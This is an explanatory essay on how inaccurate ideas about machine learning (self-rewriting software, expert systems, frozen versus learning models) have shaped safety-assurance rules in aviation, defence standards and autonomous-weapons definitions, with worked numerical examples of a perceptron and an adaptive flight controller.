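# How mistaken pictures of machine learning have shaped AI assurance rules in defence, aviation and medicine

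## How learned systems work and what an assurance rule assumes about them

An assurance rule requires evidence that a system is safe, or fit for its purpose, before it enters service or while it is in use. Armed forces apply such rules to weapons, aviation authorities to aircraft and their software, and medical regulators to devices. For most of the rules' history, engineers wrote the software in these systems line by line. Manufacturers now also use components that engineers train on data, and the authorities have had to extend existing rules to these components or write new ones.

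Anyone who drafts an assurance rule for a learned system needs some idea of how the system works. A simplified picture is usually enough to predict what the system will do and to decide what evidence to ask for. Some of the pictures of machine learning in official documents are wrong, and others were right about one generation of systems but wrong about the next. These pictures include software that rewrites itself as it runs, a lookup table with a stored answer for every case, a program of written rules, a machine with a countable list of states, and a frozen function whose behaviour in service is entirely predictable. A drafter with a wrong picture may write a wrong requirement. It is often hard to establish from the historical record whether that happened in a given case, because regulators also write odd-looking rules out of caution, because an older technology needed them, or because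 somebody copied a paragraph.

### Training, weights and freezing

In conventional software, an engineer writes the instructions that turn inputs into outputs. In machine learning, the engineer instead supplies examples and a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this works in deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes mistakes during training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. Nobody specifies what the units should respond to, but in an image model the first layers may come to detect edges, and deeper layers may combine edges into faces.

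Running a trained model on a new input is called inference, and it normally doesn't change the weights. According to *SoftModel* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning in service, developers today almost always train a neural model first and then hold its weights constant. Such a model is called frozen, though aviation engineers tend to call it "static". The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a static model as one whose weights and architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) do not change once it is in service.

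Engineers can replace a frozen model by retraining, which means training again in the laboratory, perhaps on data collected in service, and releasing the result as a new version. Agogino and colleagues describe this replacement of one static model with another as typical. In online learning, the weights change while the system is in service, in response to the data it receives there. Agogino and colleagues, however, use "online" for any training that takes examples one at a time, which can finish long before the system enters service. An engineer may therefore truthfully describe a model as a product of online learning even though its weights have not changed since release. From here on, "online learning" means learning in service.

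### A classifier with three weights

The whole process can be written in a few lines of arithmetic. *Linear Classification with Perceptrons*, Adams's notes for a Princeton course, gives the training rule for the perceptron, a one-unit classifier. Frank Rosenblatt developed its learning algorithm in 1957. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs only the sign of the sum.

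Suppose airfield staff want to tell small drones from birds by radar (the numbers here are made up). For each object, the radar gives a speed, in tens of metres per second, and a flutter reading, which is high for beating wings. A third input is always 1. The system multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A positive sum means "drone" (+1) and a negative sum means "bird" (−1). The weight on the constant input shifts the dividing line between them. The starting weights are −0.9 for the constant, 0.4 for speed and −0.6 for flutter.

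Object A is a drone with speed 3 and flutter 1. The sum is −0.9 + (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1) = −0.3, so the classifier outputs "bird". That is a mistake, and in training a mistake triggers a correction. The rule is

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (correct label − predicted label) × input.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the middle terms come to 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2. The constant's weight rises by 0.2, the speed weight by 0.6 and the flutter weight by 0.2, giving new weights of −0.7, 1.0 and −0.4. The sum for object A is now 1.9, so the output is "drone". If the first answer had been right, the bracket would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

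Real training repeats this step over many examples, but suppose the engineers stop here, freeze the weights and switch the classifier on. The classifier then receives object B, a drone with speed 2 and flutter 1 that was not in the training data. The sum is −0.7 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 0.9, so the classifier correctly labels B a drone. The starting weights would have given −0.7 and the wrong label, so the correction for A also corrected the result for B.

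The next object, C, is a gull flying with a tailwind, and it has speed 2 and flutter 2. The sum is 0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels it a drone, although the starting weights would have classified it correctly. Because the classifier is frozen, it will make the same mistake every time it receives those values.

Suppose instead that the classifier learns online, and an observer supplies the correct label for the gull. One more step of the same rule lowers the weights to −0.9, 0.6 and −0.8. The classifier now labels the gull as a bird, but it also labels object B as a bird, although object B is a drone and the frozen classifier had it right.

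| Weights (constant, speed, flutter) | A: drone (3, 1) | B: drone (2, 1) | C: gull (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: −0.9, 0.4, −0.6 | −0.3, wrong | −0.7, wrong | −1.3, right |
| After one training step, then frozen: −0.7, 1.0, −0.4 | 1.9, right | 0.9, right | 0.5, wrong |
| After one further step in service: −0.9, 0.6, −0.8 | 0.1, right | −0.5, wrong | −1.3, right |

A modern network has far more weights and a more elaborate update rule, but correcting its answer to one input can still spoil its answer to another. The severe form is called catastrophic forgetting, and *SoftModel* treats it as the central obstacle to learning in service. This is one reason manufacturers freeze the weights. Another is "loss of certification", which *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies as the binding constraint on continued learning. The benchmark reports, security reviews and any outside sign-off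 all refer to one particular set of weights, and an update produces a different set.

Most machine learning systems do not get better by themselves with use, although many people believe they do. *10 Misunderstandings About Machine Learning*, a leaflet from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), includes this belief in its list. It explains that a deployed model that receives no further training will not learn from incoming data, and that its performance may get worse.

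### Generalisation and distribution shift

A frozen model can perform worse over time, even though its weights stay the same, because the inputs it receives change.

Every learned system has an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the airfield, that might be objects within two kilometres, in daylight, in any season. Such a domain may contain infinitely many inputs, so engineers cannot test them all and have to estimate the system's performance. They keep some examples out of training as test data, then measure the error on both the training and test data. A model's generalisation is how well it does on inputs from outside its training data. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of its training examples and 4% of its test examples, the generalisation gap is three percentage points. Agogino and colleagues note that what matters is performance on the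 true spread of inputs in service. That spread is unknown, so the test data stand in for it.

The substitution works only if the test data are independent of the training data and both resemble the data the system receives in use. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in service. Agogino and colleagues give changes in weather and time of day as examples. At the airfield, the cause might be the autumn migration. If the engineers recorded their examples in winter, when few gulls flew past on a tailwind, then October brings many objects like C, and the error rate rises even though the software has no fault and the weights haven't changed. AEPD calls this case data drift and distinguishes it from concept drift, where the inputs stay much the same but their correct interpretation changes. A hospital that adopts a new definition of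 a disease creates concept drift immediately, because the same scans now call for different labels.

Small disturbances to the inputs are a separate worry. Agogino and colleagues call a model robust when its intended behaviour survives a bounded variation in its input, such as a slightly noisy flutter reading. (Language models bring a further complication: earlier text in a conversation is part of the input, so later answers can change while the weights stay frozen.)

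### An assurance rule is an inference

Agogino and colleagues define assurance as "justified confidence that a product or service can be relied upon". Test reports can justify that confidence only once someone has connected them to a conclusion. Every assurance rule makes such a connection, whether or not its drafters wrote it down. It treats particular evidence as support for a particular safety claim, on the assumption that the system works in a certain way.

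Engineers who do write it down call the result an assurance case. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway lists its components as claims, arguments and evidence, and insists that the assumptions be stated too. For example, the claim that better helmets will reduce concussion in football assumes that "football" means the American game. The claim makes sense in Edinburgh, Indiana, but not in Edinburgh, Scotland, where "football" usually means soccer.

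DO-178C is the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, and its requirements concern whether software meets its specification. Holloway found the standard "mostly rationale-free" and had to reconstruct why meeting these requirements should make an aircraft safe. The standard assumes that an earlier safety analysis has already put everything needed for safety into the specification, so software that meets the specification is safe. Holloway adds that correctness does not guarantee safety in general, but only under this assumption. A reader could follow every requirement in the standard without noticing how much depends on someone else having done that analysis fully.

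This gap between evidence and claim is typical. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway, points out that DO-178C never requires a direct measure of what the software contributes to safety. Its requirements all concern things an assessor can check, such as whether a review took place. People then argue, usually implicitly, that software is fit for use because it conforms to the standard. Aviation software has a good record, and soon after the committee finished DO-178C in 2011, Holloway called the empirical evidence for the previous edition quite strong. The later paper with Graydon is more cautious. It notes that the developers' care might explain both the conformity and the safety, and that a standard that suited past systems might suit more complex or more autonomous ones less well. The second point bears on machine learning, because a good record earned with written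 programs shows only that the old assumptions were adequate for programs of that kind.

The engineers at the airfield test the frozen classifier on 1,000 recorded objects, and it gets 980 right. The recordings are independent of the training data, and the labels and the count are accurate. The engineers infer that the classifier will be right about 98% of the time over the coming year. This inference needs at least two assumptions, that the weights in service will be the weights they tested and that the objects in service will resemble the recordings. If the classifier in fact learns online, the first assumption fails, because the test report describes weights that are no longer in use. If the weights stay fixed but the migration brings objects unlike those in the recordings, the second fails. In either case the classifier might still happen to be right 98% of the time, but the report is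 no longer a reason to expect it.

The assumption about weights can also fail in more ordinary ways. Engineers may prune unused connections or otherwise alter a trained model to fit it onto aircraft hardware, so Agogino and colleagues want its performance measured again after the conversion.

A mistaken picture of a learned system can also lead a reviewer to reject good evidence. Suppose a reviewer believes that the frozen classifier rewrites itself from day to day. The reviewer will dismiss a sound test report, because if the belief were true, a test of last month's system would show little about today's. Specialists call anything that undoes an argument from evidence to a claim a defeater, and *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) builds a method around looking for them. The reviewer in this example has imagined a defeater,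 but a mistaken picture can also hide a real one.

A rule that requires developers to trace every behaviour of a system to a written requirement assumes that such a requirement exists. That assumption fits conventional aircraft development, where engineers break high-level requirements into smaller ones until each piece of the software corresponds to a written requirement. Agogino and colleagues explain that this works less well for a learned component, especially one that interprets images or other sensor readings, because the detailed requirements are in the data. No one at the airfield wrote a requirement that a gull has a flutter reading above some value. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly warns, in a paper on its approach to AI, that breaking requirements down in this way may not fully describe the behaviour of data-driven systems.

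### Kempton's thermostats

A mistaken picture of how a system works does not always lead to wrong actions, so we cannot reliably infer people's pictures from what they do. The best-known demonstration concerns central heating.

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) studied how American householders understood their thermostats. He used "folk theory" for what psychologists were calling a mental model, a set of ideas that people pick up from experience and from one another and use to make predictions and guide what they do. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about energy use, eight more detailed interviews with 12 people about heating, and thermostat settings recorded automatically every hour for two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

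Kempton found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, which is roughly correct, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas tap, so turning it further makes the furnace produce heat faster. The clearest valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man who described himself as ignorant about thermostats but gave a complete, consistent and entirely wrong account of how they work. Two of the 12 people held the valve theory in full, and at least three more held part of it. From these results, a Welsh survey and an unpublished survey of college students, Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least some of the valve theory. He acknowledged that the studies behind this estimate were limited.

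The wrong theory worked surprisingly well. Valve theorists turn the heat up when the weather gets colder. Feedback theorists see no need to, but it helps in many houses, where draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold on such days. Valve theorists who come home to a cold house set the dial too high. This doesn't speed up the furnace, but it does make a chilled person comfortable sooner, because the walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature. Valve theorists also expect lower settings to use less fuel. They are right, but because a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman told Kempton that her husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, argued that turning the heating down and up again saved no fuel, because reheating everything in the house would use more than leaving the setting alone. He understood the thermostat better than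 Bill did, but he reached a false conclusion because he lacked a theory of heat loss.

The valve theory also had drawbacks. It encouraged people to adjust the dial all day, and anyone who forgot to turn it back down wasted fuel. It was hard to give up, too. Bill worked out part of the feedback theory under questioning, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

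Kempton's method has a weakness that would also affect anyone using it to study regulators. He had no interviews with the New Jersey families whose thermostat settings he tracked, so he had to infer their theories from their behaviour. In one house the setting changed almost every waking hour. He attributed this to a valve theory, but conceded in a footnote that the cause might be a family quarrel about the temperature. Bill shows the reverse problem. He believed that a higher setting would heat the house faster, but he sometimes refrained from turning it up because of what he called a Calvinist feeling that it was sinful, so on those days he behaved exactly like someone with the right theory.

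Later British work has not removed the difficulty. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* looked for timer and switch theories in addition to Kempton's two, and again found people with distinct and inaccurate models of their heating. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* tracked the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year and sorted the households by how often they adjusted the controls. About a quarter hardly ever did, but we cannot tell from the settings alone whether a resident understands thermostats perfectly or has never thought about them.

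### When is a requirement distorted?

A requirement in a regulation is like a setting on Bill's dial. It is visible, and the idea behind it usually is not. A requirement counts as distorted if its drafters would have written something different had they pictured the system correctly, and to establish that takes more than finding a wrong sentence near an unwelcome rule. Four conditions have to hold together:

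1. The text states the picture or presupposes it.
2. The picture is false of the systems in scope at the time.
3. A true picture would have led to a different requirement.
4. No other reason explains the requirement better.

Suppose one clause for the airfield requires monthly tests "to detect changes the system has made to itself", and another requires monthly tests without giving a reason. Only the first shows that its author thinks the classifier rewrites itself. The second makes sense for a frozen model, provided the tests use fresh recordings, because they would detect the effect of the autumn gulls. A critic who read the same mistaken belief into the second clause would have no evidence for it.

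The words "at the time" keep us from judging old rules unfairly. Graydon and Holloway mention a ban on most backward branches, which are jumps to an earlier point in a program. The ban may well have prevented errors when programmers worked in assembly language, which is very close to machine code, but it does not apply to most modern languages. The people who wrote such a ban understood the technology they had, and the technology later changed. Their rule is out of date, which calls for a different remedy than a mistaken rule does. The words "in scope" matter just as much. Most learned systems are frozen in service, but some keep learning, and researchers are working to make more of them do so. A rule that covers only systems that update themselves is therefore not mistaken in describing them that way.

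The third condition is the lesson of the thermostat example. Suppose a drafter believes that learned software alters itself and therefore requires strict records of which version is running. The belief is wrong about the airfield's classifier, but the requirement is still right, and a better-informed drafter would have written it too, because retraining produces new versions and a test report applies to only one of them. Agogino and colleagues consider this kind of record-keeping, called configuration management, paramount for learned components.

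Most disputes will be about the fourth condition, because drafters rarely record their reasons, and the reasons they do record can be thin. For example, DO-178C requires developers of moderately critical software to confirm that their tests execute every statement in the program at least once. Holloway found that the official rationale, published separately, contains only a statement that the committee "deemed" this satisfactory. With so little on record, caution, an older technology or borrowed wording could also explain a rule. Attributing the rule to a mistaken picture requires evidence that favours that explanation over the others, such as drafts, definitions, stated purposes or testimony from people who took part in the drafting. Without such evidence, it is fair to conclude only that the picture may have played a part and that nobody has shown it did.

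### Three kinds of harm

A distorted requirement can block a safe system. If the airfield's regulator bans "systems that learn", meaning systems that change in use, but defines the term carelessly, the ban will also cover the frozen classifier. The airfield then goes without a drone detector that might have performed well. The loss is hard to see because nobody observes what the detector would have done.

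A rule based on a mistaken picture can also require evidence that shows little. A regulator who fears that the classifier is rewriting itself might order the airfield to run the same 1,000 recordings through it every morning. A frozen classifier will get the same 980 right each time. Staff could confirm that the weights have not changed by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from the stored file that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file does. That takes a moment, and the daily test adds almost no further evidence while creating more work and paperwork.

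A mistaken picture can also leave a real risk unexamined. This is the most dangerous of the three outcomes because everyone involved may believe that the matter is closed. Here the mistake is the opposite one, assuming that a function is safe because it is frozen. A regulator who assumes this might require only the checksum. The checksum could then match every morning through September and October, and the inspector could sign each time, while the classifier repeatedly reported gulls as drones.

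## Software that rewrites itself, in safety standards and aviation

Some programs do alter their own instructions while running, and these are called self-modifying. This was ordinary practice on the earliest computers that held programs in memory. To add up a list of numbers, a programmer might write the instruction "add the number in cell 100" and have the program increase the address in that instruction by one, so that the next pass added the number in cell 101. Later processors could keep the address in a separate register, which made the technique mostly unnecessary, though programmers still used it where memory was short.

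Reviewers have good reason to dislike programs that rewrite themselves. The printed listing shows only the initial instructions, and a test covers only the versions that happen to arise during it.

The airfield classifier does not rewrite its own instructions, even when it learns online. Its three weights are data that those instructions read. Learning from the gull changed the weights but none of the instructions.

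| What happens | Instructions | Weights | Does an earlier test report still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying code runs | Change in service | There may be none | Only if the tests covered every version the program can turn into |
| A frozen model runs | Stay the same | Stay the same | Yes, for inputs like those in the test |
| A model learns online | Stay the same | Change in service | No, unless the evidence covers the learning too |
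| Engineers retrain a model | Usually stay the same | A new set, released as a new version | No, the new version needs its own tests |

A changed weight can alter a system's behaviour as much as a changed instruction, so the test report need not distinguish between them, but the wording of a rule must. If the airfield's regulator required a checksum of the program alone, the checksum would be the same before and after the classifier learned from the gull, even though the classifier had begun to mislabel object B.

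### NATO's rule for munitions

NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016), which covers the computers in weapons and related equipment, explicitly forbids software that modifies itself. A clause headed "Unauthorized Access" requires designers to prevent unauthorised or accidental changes to the software, and ends, "This includes preventing self-modification of the code." The clause does not mention AI or learning.

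The surrounding clauses suggest that the drafters were worried about programs damaging themselves by accident. They prefer processors that keep instructions and data in separate memories. They want the safety kernel, a small protected program that enforces safe behaviour, to sit in memory that the computer cannot overwrite, and they require periodic checks that safety-related code is intact. One passage gives the example of a program that writes to the eleventh element of a ten-element array. NATO warns that the consequences of such an error are hard to predict because they depend on what the program overwrites and with what. This hazard exists whether or not the system contains a neural network.

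The clause leaves a gap for learned components, because a model that learns online changes its weights but not its code. A developer could therefore comply with the clause and still field a weapon whose behaviour changes over time. A separate clause protects the integrity of data as the computer loads them, but an online learner would change the approved weights after loading them.

NATO's ban on patches is also hard to apply to learned components. It requires developers to write every change in the source language and compile it before installation. A retrained model is a new file of numbers that nobody wrote in a source language, so a developer and an assessor could reasonably disagree about whether it is a patch, new software or new data. They would have some freedom to settle this, because NATO describes the guidance as a reference, not a compliance document.

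### "Artificial intelligence" in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. It grades those functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Part 3 of the standard rates software techniques at each level, including "artificial intelligence fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives that technique's rating as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level, which is a strong discouragement but not a ban.

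Part 7 of the standard explains the technique, in text from 2000 that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced in *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009). It describes AI-based systems that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance while the equipment is running. These systems are attractive because engineers might derive the rules directly from the specifications and check the rules against them. This describes an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people, and the two works listed as further reading are a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems. Using "AI" to mean expert systems was normal at the time. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) note that the agency's own 1994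 handbook chapter on AI also concentrated on expert systems.

So the entry is about neither trained weights nor software that rewrites itself. It gives no direct reason for the committee's advice against the technique, but it refers the reader to a warning that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to repair them, because error-correcting codes can properly correct only a predetermined fraction of errors. The committee probably worried that a running system would try to repair itself and get the repair wrong. It does not seem to have objected to every use of AI, since a nearby entry describes the "safety bag", an independent computer that prevents the main one from doing anything unsafe, and the only reference for that entry is a 1986 paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

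Readers have since given the entry a wider meaning. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes AI as "previously forbidden" in infrastructure under IEC 61508. The Analog Devices post omits the words "fault correction", presents the rating as guidance on AI in general, and lists machine learning as another name for AI. The table entry in the railway software standard now reads "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". *Railway Applications*, a 2026 draft amendment to that standard, would keep the entry and add guidance on uses not critical to safety.

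The wider reading is more reasonable than its origin suggests. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, observes that engineers can mostly verify rule-based AI with standard methods, whereas IEC 61508's techniques cannot handle a trained network whose internal workings are hard to analyse. The drafters thus discouraged one use of a kind of AI that their methods suited fairly well, and later readers applied the warning to trained networks, where it is more warranted.

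### A controller that learns in flight

Neither of these rules concerned a system that learns in service, but NASA built and flew one. NASA was responding to an accident in July 1989, when a United Airlines DC-10 lost the use of all its control surfaces and the crew could steer only by varying engine thrust. NASA later modified an MD-11 airliner to fly on engine thrust alone and landed it that way in 1995.

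In the early 2000s NASA tested its Intelligent Flight Control System on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. As Ladkin describes it, the system was meant to let the pilot fly with normal control movements after some control surfaces had stopped working, for example through battle damage, and to improve certain manoeuvres beyond what the standard controls allowed. NASA used two types of neural network. Engineers trained one on the ground, and it supplied a fixed description of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The other adjusted its weights in flight to make up for differences between the aircraft's expected and actual responses.

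A toy version with one adjustable number shows why testing such a controller beforehand is so hard (the figures are invented). The pilot demands a roll rate. The controller multiplies the demand by a gain, which plays the part of a weight, and sends the result to the control surfaces. The aircraft's response is that command multiplied by the effectiveness of the surfaces. The error is the demand minus the response, and after each step the controller adjusts itself:

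new gain = old gain + learning rate × error × demand.

This has the same form as the perceptron rule. On a healthy aircraft the effectiveness is 1 and the gain is 1, so the response equals the demand, the error is zero and the gain never changes. Even a hundred uneventful test flights would therefore not test the adaptation.

Now damage halves the effectiveness to 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The pilot makes a gentle demand of 1. The response is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the gain rises to 1.25. The next response is 0.625, and the one after is about 0.72. The gain approaches 2, where the aircraft responds normally again, as the designers intended.

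Suppose instead that the pilot reacts to the damage with a demand of 3. The first response is 1.5, which leaves an error of 1.5. The gain therefore jumps to 3.25 and the next response is 4.9, far too much. The controller then cuts the gain to 0.44, and the response falls to 0.66. Each error is a quarter larger than the one before, in the opposite direction. The software has no bug, and it uses the same formula that worked in the previous example.

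The algebra explains the difference. Changing the gain by (learning rate × error × demand) changes the response by that amount times the effectiveness times the demand, so

new error = old error × (1 − learning rate × effectiveness × demand²).

The error shrinks only if the product after the minus sign lies between 0 and 2. The product is 0.25 for the gentle demand and 2.25 for the violent one.

A conventional test report describes a controller with a gain of 1, but in the damaged aircraft the gain changes after one step. The new gain depends on the damage and on everything the pilot has demanded since, and there are far too many possible histories to test one by one. The controller also helps to produce its own training data. A bad update moves the aircraft, and that movement determines the next update, whereas a bad update in the airfield classifier produces a wrong label.

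Engineers can try to verify the learning rule instead of each controller it produces. If they can show that the effectiveness never exceeds 1 and the demand never exceeds 3, any learning rate below 2/9, or about 0.22, keeps the error shrinking. But a safe rate can make learning slower. At a rate of 0.1, the error shrinks under the violent demand, but under the gentle demand the damaged aircraft takes 14 steps to halve its error, compared with three at the old rate. The guarantee also requires designers to know the limits of the damage in advance, even though they add adaptation to deal with damage they could not foresee. If a bent surface now pushes the aircraft the wrong way, the effectiveness is negative and every update makes the error worse, whatever the rate.

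A real aircraft also has delays, noisy sensors and movements that affect one another, so engineers seldom get such a clean bound. Ladkin quotes Nguyen and Jacklin, who wrote in 2010 that the approach at the time was to verify these controllers "over an exhaustive state space" by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs large numbers of randomly varied simulated flights. But a random sample isn't exhaustive, however large it is. NASA had other protection during its experiments, because the aircraft carried human pilots and flew over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert. Airlines have to fly over populated areas and can't take the risks that test pilots accept.

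### What the FAA's study found

Wilkinson and colleagues examined how far DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B, could cover adaptive software used by airlines. NASA's Langley Research Center carried out the first phase of the study and the manufacturer Honeywell the second. The researchers found that the basic conflict was between adaptive software and a premise of system safety assurance, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. An adaptive system that breaks this premise needs some other justification.

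The study defined an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through an active feedback process when the system or its surroundings change. This definition covers many mechanisms and, read loosely, it includes Kempton's thermostats. The team soon discovered that the terms used in aviation did not reflect current machine learning. For example, the study's brief was to contrast adaptive systems with "deterministic" ones, but the toy roll controller is both. Given the same starting gain and sensor readings, it will go through the same changes every time, but the engineers don't know the readings before the flight.

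Honeywell sorted the mechanisms into a taxonomy and concluded that it was hard to say in general which DO-178C objectives still worked for adaptive systems, but possible for a particular system. The team therefore took one adaptive controller as an example and recorded how adaptation affected each objective in the standard. It also identified additional objectives for the whole system and recommended that developers consider adaptation from the system level down rather than leave it to the software team.

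The roll controller shows why this is sensible. DO-178C can give good evidence that the software calculates the update formula correctly, but the danger in the example came from correctly calculating a formula with too high a learning rate. Holloway's reconstruction of DO-178C showed that the standard relies on an earlier safety analysis to put everything necessary into the specification. For an adaptive controller, that analysis has to establish how fast the controller may adapt, how large an error is tolerable while it adapts, and what damage it must handle.

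Electrotechnical standards have had trouble with adaptive control for a different reason. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. As Ladkin reads it, the report treats an AI component as an oracle, a store of knowledge that a conventional algorithm consults. That description fits some theorem provers but not the NF-15B design, in which the network operated without being queried and the adaptive controller issued commands that moved the aircraft. According to TR 5469, the algorithm that consults the model has no functional safety role of its own. An adaptive controller, however, is one of the main things safety depends on.

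Part of Ladkin's argument depends on TR 5469's description of the output as a prediction, which the document offers only as an example. The objection about the safety role is stronger and does not depend on that description. TR 5469 contains no mandatory requirements, but Ladkin warns that courts and other outsiders pay little attention to this when they consult such documents to learn what a profession considers good practice.

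### Learned and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, whose first version dates from July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change in its operating environment. The older documents lacked this distinction. Learned AI goes through training and safety assurance before use. The agency avoided the terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think they referred to an internet connection.

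A developer of learned AI may collect data in service, train the model further and release an update, but each new version must go through safety assurance. For learning AI, the FAA accepts that nobody can approve every version, so the evidence must be about the learning process itself, such as a calculation of a safe learning rate. It suggests that these systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA also gives learning systems a lower priority. In 2024 it thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, but it expected learning systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

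Another of the roadmap's principles is "Avoid Personification". The FAA wants people to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and the agency avoids speaking of "trust in AI". One reason is that human-sounding language tends to obscure the designer's responsibility. The other is that pilots need to know how their equipment fails, and it fails differently from a human colleague.

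This second reason applies to the picture of software that rewrites itself, although the agency doesn't make the connection. People gain experience with every flight, so a pilot who thinks of a landing aid as a trainee may expect it to do better the evening after it misreads a runway in low sun. If its weights are frozen, it will misread the runway again in the same light.

The split therefore corrects the old picture for most machine learning and rightly keeps it for the systems it fits. But it lacks a useful middle category for systems whose behaviour changes in flight only within limits set in advance. Conventional flight controllers often switch between gains that engineers have chosen and tested for different speeds and altitudes. A learned system could switch between several frozen sets of weights in the same way, and engineers could test every set, and the switching, beforehand. A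 controller whose gain can move only between 0.9 and 1.1 is also much easier to assure than one whose gain has no limits, yet the roadmap classes both as learning AI.

The roadmap is less careful about frozen models. It contrasts systems that keep changing with "fixed and deterministic" algorithms, and it calls a trained model "just a mathematical function" whose implementation is "entirely traditional". These descriptions can all be true even if nobody knows what the function will do with an untested input. The FAA knows about this problem. It says elsewhere that engineers cannot trace a network's thousands of weights to higher-level requirements, and it plans research into the aberrant behaviour of learned systems. It also refers to "the stochastic nature of AI", which is hard to reconcile with "deterministic".

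The roadmap calls for research on whether designers can describe the operating environment adequately, but it doesn't explain how an operator would notice that the description no longer fits, which is its main omission. Developers must consider in advance the full range of conditions that a learned system will meet. If conditions later move outside that range, the aircraft's continuing safety programme deals with the change as it would for a traditional design. The range for a traditional design usually consists of quantities the aircraft measures, such as speed, altitude and temperature. For a camera-based landing aid, the change might be a new style of runway lighting, and no standard instrument shows that an image is unlike the training data.

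### What a rule on weight changes should require

NATO's clause does not meet the first of the four conditions for a distorted requirement, because it describes self-modifying code rather than learned systems. That description is correct, and the ban would be sensible for a weapon that contains a neural network. The IEC entry does not meet the second condition, because its picture of AI as a set of written rules matched the systems its drafters had in mind. Distrust of automatic repairs explains the entry's rating, so there is no need to assume that the drafters misunderstood machine learning.

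The railway entry is harder to judge because whoever put machine learning into the title may have believed that trained models rewrite themselves. Complexity and the lack of accepted verification methods would explain the entry equally well, and its wording doesn't favour the first explanation. The FAA's low priority for learning AI applies only to systems that change in service, and the roll controller shows that this caution is justified.

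A better rule would explicitly treat the weights file as part of the controlled software, so that the checksums NATO wants for code would also cover the weights, both at loading and during service. Reviewers could then verify whether a model is frozen, instead of relying on a general belief about machine learning.

The rule should require tests of each retrained version on fresh data and on cases the previous version got right, since correcting the error on one input can cause an error on another. The FAA wants the effort for a revision to be sufficient and proportionate. That seems right, because an expensive approval process gives a manufacturer a reason to leave a known fault unfixed.

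If a system's weights change in service, the developer should have to state which weights can change, within what limits, by what formula and in response to what data. The evidence should cover the whole permitted range, and the tests should include simulated damage, because an undamaged aircraft may never trigger the adaptation. The system also needs a way to return to the last approved weights, and a record of each change so that investigators can determine which weights were in use.

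Finally, the rule should require an independent monitor where a bad update could cause an accident. Ladkin places any such safeguard between the adaptive controller and the actuators, which move the control surfaces. The monitor can be fixed, conventional software, much like IEC 61508's safety bag, so engineers can verify it by existing methods. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. Often it will be because the backup can do less. A simple controller might keep a damaged aircraft level but be unable to land it. The monitor would then give the crew time, but would not remove the need for evidence about the adaptive controller.

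## Weapons that keep learning after they are fielded

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2017 they handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus. The group first had to settle what counts as such a weapon, and one definition it received required the weapon to be able to learn.

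### China's fifth characteristic

*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes a position paper that China submitted in April 2018, which lists five characteristics of these weapons. The first four are that the weapon is lethal, that no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task, that nobody can stop it once it has started, and that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. The fifth is "evolution", meaning that the device learns autonomously by interacting with its environment and expands its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

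This is a rather dramatic form of online learning. Suppose an army connects the airfield's classifier to a gun that fires, without human approval, whenever the output is "drone". If the weights are frozen, the gun chooses and attacks its own targets but never evolves. A definition that requires all five characteristics would therefore exclude it, along with every existing weapon that runs a frozen model. The gun would be excluded even if it had no off switch and fired at everything in range. Kania similarly points out that a weapon with a shutdown mechanism, or one that could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, would not meet the definition.

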